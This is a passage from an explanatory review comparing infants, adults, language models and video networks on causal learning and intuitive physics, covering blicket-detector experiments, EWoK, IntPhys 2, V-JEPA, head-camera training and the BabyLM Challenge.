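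The review found much stronger evidence that the mittens help infants understand other people's reaching. In one experiment, three-month-olds trained with the mittens for 200 seconds, then watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, trained infants looked longer if the person reached for the other toy, but untrained infants did not. This suggests that the trained infants had noticed which toy the person wanted. Some of this understanding comes without practice, though, since untrained infants of this age can already expect a hand to take the direct route to its goal.

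### Understanding actions one cannot perform

In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Despite some differences between individuals, the participants recognised, predicted and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as other people did. This counts against theories that we understand other people's actions by silently simulating them in the parts of the brain that control our own movements. If those theories were right, people born without arms should have trouble understanding what others do with theirs.

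This is good evidence that people don't have to perform a particular movement to understand it, and it weakens the idea that language models do badly on movement ratings because they have never moved. However, these people had bodies and had watched other people's hands all their lives, unlike a text-only model.

### Choosing what to test

A learner who acts can also decide what to find out. In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds events that seemed impossible, such as a ball passing through a wall or a toy car staying up with nothing beneath it. When given the toy afterwards, these infants explored it more than infants who had seen an ordinary event did. They tended to bang the ball that had passed through the wall and drop the car that had floated, actions suited to what had surprised them. Infants therefore use their early expectations about objects to decide what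 to investigate, whereas a network in pretraining receives the same next document however badly it predicted the last one.

Even younger infants seem to enjoy having an effect. In studies from the 1970s, researchers tied a ribbon from a mobile to a three-month-old's foot, so kicking moved the mobile. In similar studies, infants kept producing an effect even though they only glanced at it to check that it had worked. They smiled and cooed when they controlled it, but not when it happened regardless of what they did. In later work, infants alternated between kicking and keeping still, as an experimenter would.

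Yiu and colleagues explain this with empowerment, an idea from research on artificial agents. An agent's empowerment is high if it can bring about many different outcomes and reliably choose between them. The measure is the mutual information between its actions A and their outcomes O:

$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$$

H(O) is how unpredictable the outcome is to somebody who doesn't know the action, and H(O | A) is how unpredictable it is to somebody who does. An agent's empowerment is the largest difference, H(O) − H(O | A), that it can reach by varying its actions. Empowerment is meant to improve on simple curiosity, because an agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck watching television static, which is always new but outside its control.

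Yiu and colleagues tested whether people look for this combination of variety and control. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned a star into another star. With three slots used equally often, the machines have these values:

| Machine | H(O) | H(O given A) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same size | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size matches the slot | 1.58 bits | 0 | 1.58 bits |
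| Size is random | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 |

The researchers then added an "extra small" slot to each machine and asked for a star smaller than any so far. The correct slot, on the matching machine, was chosen by 46 per cent of children and 81 per cent of adults, compared with the 33 per cent the researchers expected from guessing. When asked to make hats of different sizes, children chose a suitable slot 56 per cent of the time and adults 87 per cent. Many also worked out that the same machine would control the brightness of light bulbs.

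Children therefore notice which causes they can use and apply them to new things, although in this experiment they learned about the machines by watching a narrator. It is less clear that they seek empowerment for its own sake. When asked which machine they would keep for work, 49 per cent of the children chose the matching one. For play, which is closer to the idea of an internal reward, their choices were spread about evenly over the three machines, with only 31 per cent choosing the matching one. Adults preferred the matching machine for both.

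### The same puzzle for people and language models

The standard test of causal learning in children is the blicket detector, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. It is a box that lights up or plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Blickets are new to the children, so they have to work out which objects are blickets from how the box responds. Under an OR rule, any blicket turns the box on, while under an AND rule, all of them must be on it at once. Adults tend to assume an OR rule, but preschoolers more readily accept an AND rule when the evidence supports it.

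Language models did poorly in early comparisons. Yiu and colleagues cite a 2022 blicket study by Eliza Kosoy, Gopnik and others as part of their evidence that these models have "very limited causal inference and learning capacities". *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that 17 models, including GPT-4, scored near chance in 2024 on questions about which causes can be inferred from a set of correlations.

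Newer models do better when they can run their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults and six models could test any combination of four objects on a machine. In the models' trials, two of the objects were causes. There are 16 possible sets of causes and two possible rules, so the learner starts with 32 explanations, or 5 bits of uncertainty. Under an OR rule, an object that works alone shows the learner both that it is a cause and that the rule is OR. Under an AND rule, every object fails alone, and the learner can't tell whether a pair that works contains one cause or two until they have tried its objects separately. The table shows how often the adults and each model found both the rule and the exact causes.

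| Learner | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the models lag behind the best people on AND rules, but they defined the best people as those with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult and, when it succeeded, used slightly fewer tests (10.4 against 11.2). The other five models did worse than adults on AND rules. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) suggests one reason for such differences. In its version of the blicket task, models that were less inclined to run tests that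 could only confirm their current guess solved the puzzle more often.

These results show that some language models can experiment well in a small world described in text. Text prediction alone may not have taught them to, because developers also trained at least the reasoning models, such as GPT-5, by trial and error. The study included no children.

Its results for people are more useful for deciding whether a learner must act. Another 102 adults each watched the tests and results of one person from the active group. Under the AND rule, 69 per cent of the active adults identified the right objects, compared with only 45 per cent of the observers. A further 102 proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests, and only 12 per cent of them succeeded. This mismatch makes their score hard to interpret.

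The observers had the same evidence as the people they watched, so a lack of information does not explain why they did worse. They may have paid less attention, or the tests may not have addressed the explanations they had in mind. Other learners need not share this weakness, and a network that extracted everything from the record would lose nothing by not having run the tests itself.

### A theorem about capable agents

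Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, however an agent was trained, if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, it must contain a model that predicts how its environment responds to its actions.

The proof recovers the agent's model from its choices. Suppose a robot's throws land in a bucket with probability 0.7, and it can meet its goal in either of two ways: by raising its left arm and then landing at most k of its next ten throws, or by raising its right arm and then landing more than k. If k is 6, the right arm is the better choice, with a 65 per cent chance of success. If k is 7, the left arm is better, with 62 per cent. A competent robot therefore switches arms between k = 6 and k = 7, which shows that its throws succeed roughly 0.7 of the time. By repeating this for every action and state, an outsider can reconstruct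 the whole forward model without looking inside the robot.

If P is the true probability that an action leads to some state and P̂ is the estimate, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is the fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. With P = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the largest possible error is about 0.22 for goals of 10 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,000. A second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only goals one step away needs no such model.

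The original proof assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions and showed that a smaller set of goals is enough. Both versions assume that every state can be reached from every other, which is false in a world where a glass can break and not be restored.

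The theorem does not directly cover a text predictor, because a predictor has no goals and chooses no actions. A low loss does not show whether it could steer anything to a goal many steps away. If somebody turned the predictor into an agent and it proved competent at enough such goals, the theorem would apply, however the agent was trained. Critics such as LeCun doubt that it would be that competent. The taxi network trained on shortest routes predicted turns almost perfectly but got lost after a few forced detours, so accurate prediction does not guarantee such competence.

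The theorem of Richens and colleagues also does not imply that a learner must act to acquire a model. They trained agents on records of random actions in an environment with 20 states, and could still recover a fairly accurate forward model from the agents' choices.

The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent learns every causal relationship. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can achieve all its goals without knowing which of two things that change at the same moment causes the other. In the hall, for example, an agent whose actions never set the lamp or the fan separately could predict both perfectly without knowing how they are wired. It would need to know this if somebody rewired the hall.

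### Other people's experiments

Defenders of text prediction can reply that text describes millions of experiments other people have run. Cooks write about what happened when they left out the eggs, and programmers post the error they got after changing a line.

Children use other people's actions as evidence too. In a study that Yiu and colleagues describe, two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, which made a light come on. They then pushed the car into the block themselves to turn on the light. When the car had moved by itself, they learned to expect the light and looked towards it, but didn't try to turn it on. Children start trying in that case at about four. So young children can learn from an action without performing it, but it helps if they see somebody else perform it.

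However, most actions in text were not experiments. People act for reasons, and those reasons may also explain the outcome. If Ann turns on the lamp only on hot evenings, when her brother turns on the fan, her diary entries will mention the lamp and the fan together, although neither affects the other. To find out whether the lamp affects the fan, somebody has to switch the lamp for reasons unrelated to the weather. The taxi networks learned a better map from random walks than from purposeful routes, probably for a similar reason. Text helps somewhat, because it contains explanations as well as events, and Ann may write that it was hot.

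A learner that only reads also cannot run new tests. A learner that chooses its own tests can in principle find the right one of 32 possible explanations in five tests, if each rules out half of those that remain. Written records may describe the same test a thousand times and never mention the one that would identify the right explanation. This limits a text-only model most where people know little or have not written down what they know, and hardly at all on well-documented questions such as whether eggs make a cake rise.

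Training by trial and error on tasks partly removes the limit. A model that writes a program, runs it and changes one line when it fails is intervening on something and observing the result. In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, Gopnik treats this kind of training, reinforcement learning, as a narrow form of causal learning, since it connects an agent's own actions with their outcomes. It is narrow because the only outcomes that count are rewards, so the learner investigates how things work only as far as doing so increases its reward. An infant who drops a toy car after seeing it float gets no such reward. The outcomes are also limited to what developers can set up and score, which is easy for programs and much harder for physical objects such as cups and tables.

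## Everyday physics learned from text and from video

A model can run a program to see what it does, but it cannot knock a cup off a table to see what happens. Most of what it knows about cups and tables comes from the text or video it learned to predict. Researchers have built tests of everyday physics for both kinds of model, and the video tests use a method from looking-time studies of infants.

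### Everyday physics in sentences

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (2024) describes the best-known text-based test, EWoK, in which a model has to match a short text to the situation it fits. In an invented item in the same style, one opening is "Ann put the glass on top of the book" and the other is "Ann put the book on top of the glass". Both continue with "The book is under the glass", which is true only after the first opening. The model passes if it gives the continuation a higher probability after the first opening than after the second. Both openings contain the same words, so knowing which words tend to occur together isn't enough.

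EWoK has 4,374 items in 11 areas, from social interactions such as helping and deceiving to spatial relations such as left and right. According to the journal version, *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, all 20 open models tested, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, did worse than people. The models did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations. Children develop in roughly the opposite order. They have expectations about solid objects at about four months and understand deception years later. Part of the reason may be that people write a great deal about motives and rarely mention which object is under which.

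Models from 2025 still did badly on a similar test. *WorldBench* (2026) tests one physical concept at a time, with scenes such as a ball rolling down a ramp towards a solid block. All five models that took the language-only part scored slightly better than chance, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Larger models did not always do better, as the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 beat the 72-billion one. The leading systems of late 2026 are more than a year newer, so these scores may understate what they can do.

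### Language models as simulators of a written world

EWoK mostly tests whether a model can represent a situation. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can also predict what an action will do. It uses five environments that run entirely in text. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent does household tasks by typing commands, and a program describes what happens. The researchers replaced the program with a language model. Given the history so far and the next action, the model had to write the program's response and say whether the agent had completed the task. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

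| Model | ALFWorld (household tasks) | SciWorld (science tasks) | TextWorld (text adventures) | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 9% | 46% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after further training | 99.9% | 98.6% | 71% | 79% |

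Three examples are too few to teach the physics of a kitchen, so many of the early errors were probably about the program's wording and conventions. The scores for TextWorld are also too low, because several sentences can describe the same state and only one is marked correct.

The last row is the most informative. Qwen2.5-7B is far smaller than the other models in the table, but after further training it learned a forward model that was almost perfect in two of the environments. Li and colleagues trained it on 40,000 recorded sessions for each environment (70,000 for WebShop). This was still text prediction, but in these sessions a result follows every action, which is seldom true of ordinary writing.

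Small errors could still add up over a long session, so the researchers let other language models act entirely inside the simulated environment and then replayed the same actions in the real program. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions completed the task 59 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62 per cent when the models acted in the real program from the start. In WebShop, which is much more open-ended, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent.

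As in the Othello results, a network learned the rules of a small world that programmers had made. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator also received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see, which would not be available in a real kitchen.

Later work has extended the method to computer terminals, websites and other software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a language model as a simulator also improved its predictions by 5 to 12 points in three areas left out of the training. The largest version had the best average score, 58.7, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.3. On graphical interfaces, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better, which the paper attributes to their pretraining on images as well as text.

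### Predicting the hidden part of a video

Video shows a falling glass directly, so a network that learns to predict video might pick up physics more easily. DeepMind presented an early attempt, PLATO, in 2022, along with test videos modelled on infant studies. PLATO learned its expectations from video, but its designers had built it to represent a scene as separate objects. Supporters of core knowledge could say that the most important part was therefore built in rather than learned.

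Researchers at Meta, including Yann LeCun, then tested V-JEPA, a network without built-in objects. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that V-JEPA predicts an abstract code for the video rather than its pixels. Much of what happens in a video is unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact flutter of each leaf on a tree, and a network that predicts pixels has to try to predict it anyway.

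In training, a program hides a large block of the picture for the length of a short clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a list of numbers. Another, the predictor, uses that list to guess the code of the hidden part. The loss is

$$\lVert\, p(f(\text{visible part})) - \bar{f}(\text{hidden part}) \,\rVert_1$$

where f is the encoder, p is the predictor, and the bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The encoder's slowly updated copy, f̄, computes the code of the hidden part. The slow copy helps to prevent a trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every video the same code and the error falls to zero.

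Testing uses the same formula, with the start of a video visible and the rest hidden. The size of the error measures the network's "surprise". The network sees two videos that are identical except that something impossible happens in one. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen lifts, the ball is gone. The network scores a point if its error is larger for the impossible video. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

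V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on the IntPhys benchmark, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when Garrido and colleagues showed them pairs of videos and asked which video in each pair was impossible. On simple scenes, V-JEPA, which was trained only on video, did better at identifying impossible events than much larger models trained mostly on text.

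The amount of video mattered little. A version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials still scored over 70 per cent on IntPhys. Those 128 hours are less than two weeks of a child's waking life. But unlike a child, the network saw each hour about 2,000 times, so it processed the equivalent of 30 years of video during training.

V-JEPA's successes only partly matched those of infants. It did well on hidden objects and continuous motion. It also detected violations of gravity on GRASP, but it did not beat untrained networks on solidity in either GRASP or InfLevel. Spelke's four-month-olds, by contrast, expected objects not to pass through each other but did not yet expect them to fall.

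The scores also depend on the test settings. For each property and model, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of visible frames that gave the best result. When *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting for all of GRASP, the original V-JEPA scored 50.7 per cent, no better than guessing.

### Harder videos

Since V-JEPA had nearly solved IntPhys, researchers at Meta made a harder version, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 videos with realistic lighting and backgrounds. Objects stay out of sight for longer, sometimes because the camera turns away and back. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either keeps going or changes course. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model cannot succeed by learning that one kind of movement looks odd.

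| Model | What it learned to predict | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | codes for hidden video | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | codes for hidden video, from far more data | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | mainly text, also images and video | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | mainly text, also images | not tested | 53.8% |
| People | | not tested | 96.4% |

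These are each model's best results from several runs, so typical scores would be lower. The advantage of video over text has almost disappeared. Networks that learned from video and models that learned mostly from text both score close to chance on videos that people find easy.

The gap between people and models is narrower on some tests. On the physical plausibility task in *Spatial4D-Bench* (2026), people scored 66.7 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.6 and GPT-5 38.8, where guessing would give 25. The low human score suggests that some items are unclear.

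Systems that generate video do much better on another kind of test, which scores how well the clips they generate follow physics, for instance whether solid things pass through each other. In the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 4.84 out of 5, Google's Veo 3 scored 4.80 and a recent version of Kling scored 5. A generator can do well on this test by producing common events, whereas the other tests depend on recognising an impossible event that somebody else has filmed.

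### Does a large error mean surprise?

Psychologists argue about whether infants look longer at a scene because they expected something else or merely because it is novel. A network's prediction error is similarly ambiguous. It may be large because an event is impossible or because the event is hard to predict for some other reason.

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2's error depends on how an object moves or on whether the movement is possible. They used videos of a computer-drawn ball falling towards a platform that is either solid or has a hole. The ball either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is impossible over the hole, and falling through is impossible when the platform is solid. V-JEPA 2's error was larger when the ball stopped in both settings. This was correct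 for the hole but wrong for the solid platform, so the error depended on the movement and not on whether it was possible. Baillargeon's infants had passed a similar check, since they looked longer at the full swing only when there was a box behind the screen.

V-JEPA 2 may still contain some knowledge that its error does not reveal. Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activity to tell possible from impossible videos in IntPhys 2. The probes were right 58 per cent of the time for V-JEPA 2 and 49 per cent for a network that predicts pixels, a small but real difference.

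A network can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when the impossible event becomes visible in each pair of videos, and compared the network's prediction error there with its error over the whole scene. As an illustration, they tested a V-JEPA network, early in its training on video from children's head cameras, on 150 pairs from PLATO's test set. The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs. In 19 of these, the network passed on the whole-scene measure even though its error at the marked place and time was lower for the impossible video than for the possible one. By either measure, it got fewer than half of the pairs right.

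### Learning from a child's head camera

Online videos have cuts, zooms and presenters, unlike what a child sees, so some researchers train networks on recordings from cameras that young children wore on their heads. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported in *Science* that a network trained on 61 hours of one child's recordings had learned to match many common words to pictures. The study tested vocabulary, not physics, and the network received speech that people had already transcribed into separate written words, whereas Saffran's eight-month-olds had to find the words in a stream of sound.

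In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA network on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. They then compared it with other networks on IntPhys 2, a physics test.

| Network | Training video | Hours | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | online tutorials | 128 | 54% |
| V-JEPA | children's head cameras | 472 | 50% |
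| Pixel predictor | children's head cameras | 472 | 53% |
| V-JEPA 2 | mixed online video | over 1.73 million | 52% |

All four were at or near chance. Su and colleagues suggest that the models may need action, because children can compare what they see with how they have just moved. They also point out that 472 hours is much less than a child sees. At eleven waking hours a day, a child of four and a half months has been awake for about 1,500 hours. But V-JEPA 2 had more than a thousand times those 472 hours and did no better. Action doesn't explain everything either, since infants of four and a half months cannot crawl and have barely begun to reach for things.

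Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, had much more success with similar recordings. They used 868 hours from 34 children, about three months of waking life. Their network is given one full frame and 10 per cent of another from less than half a second later, and it has to fill in the rest. The visible patches are too few to show what things look like, so the network has to get their appearance from the first frame and use the patches to work out what has moved.

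This makes the network easy to probe. To find out which parts of a picture belong to a cup, the researchers shift one small patch of the cup and let the network predict the second frame. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the cup. Shifting the patch works like an imaginary push, so the network has a simple forward model, although it never acted and its training data had no labels.

Aw and colleagues then tested physics with short clips of a hand and one or two objects. The hand might push one object into another or pull away an object's support. Their network scored close to 100 per cent in almost every category. V-JEPA 2 did too after its usual training on online video, but not when the researchers trained it on the children's recordings. When they trained their own network on 132 hours from a single child, it did about as well on most tasks, even when it saw the recordings only once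 and in roughly chronological order.

The test was easy in some respects. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the actual outcome than the first frame was, and the network received the hand's final position. The network sees only two frames, so the researchers could not test whether it keeps track of hidden objects, which was the point of the drawbridge experiment. The network learned how scenes change, but the researchers wrote the procedures that turn its predictions into answers about depth, objects and so on. They compare these procedures to circuits that evolution might have built into the brain. On this view, an infant would start with a way to learn and to use what she learns, and get the content from experience.

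### Child-sized text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that started in 2023, is a similar experiment with words. Entrants try to train the best language model on an amount of text that a child might plausibly encounter. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026), the main tracks allow up to 10 million or up to 100 million words. The larger limit is above even Frank's highest estimate of what a five-year-old has heard.

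The BabyLM tests cover mainly grammar, but they also include EWoK, as *Looking to Learn* (2025) notes. In 2024 the organisers added a track in which models could also learn from images. No entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concludes that it is still hard for current networks to use images while learning language. Training on images can even make models worse at text, which *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) tries to prevent.

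This is weak evidence that sight doesn't help a learner of language, because most of the pictures in that track were captioned photographs from the web. A photograph can show a glass on a table, but not what happens when somebody pushes it, and a caption repeats much of what the picture shows. The competition now lets entrants to its main tracks use images with text, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

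In the 2024 findings, a model's score also correlated strongly with the amount of computation used to train it. The best entries may have made up for having little data by training on it intensively, like the V-JEPA network that trained on the same 128 hours of video thousands of times.

### Senses, data or method

The amount of data looks like the weakest explanation for the gap between these networks and infants, at least for video. On IntPhys 2, a network trained on 128 hours of video scored as well as one trained on more than a million hours. More of the same data might help a better method, but with current methods it has barely improved scores on this test.

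The senses matter more. V-JEPA learned things about simple scenes from video that the multimodal language models did not show, and the models tested in EWoK did worst on the physical and spatial relations that a camera records. But sight is not enough, because networks trained on more video than anyone could watch in a lifetime failed on scenes that people find obvious.

The learning method is the factor with the best evidence behind it. Aw and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 and their own network on the same children's recordings, and only their own network did well. When they changed only how they hid parts of the two video frames, their network became much worse at tasks such as telling objects apart. For text, Li and colleagues changed the data, not the method. They gave a modest language model text in which results follow actions, and it learned to simulate two small worlds almost perfectly.

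No method has yet produced an infant's grasp of hidden objects in realistic scenes. One reason may be limited memory. V-JEPA handles clips of three or four seconds, and the network of Aw and colleagues takes two frames as input, but an infant watching the drawbridge has to remember the box for as long as the screen hides it. Language models can refer back to events from many pages earlier, but they learn about such scenes only through text.
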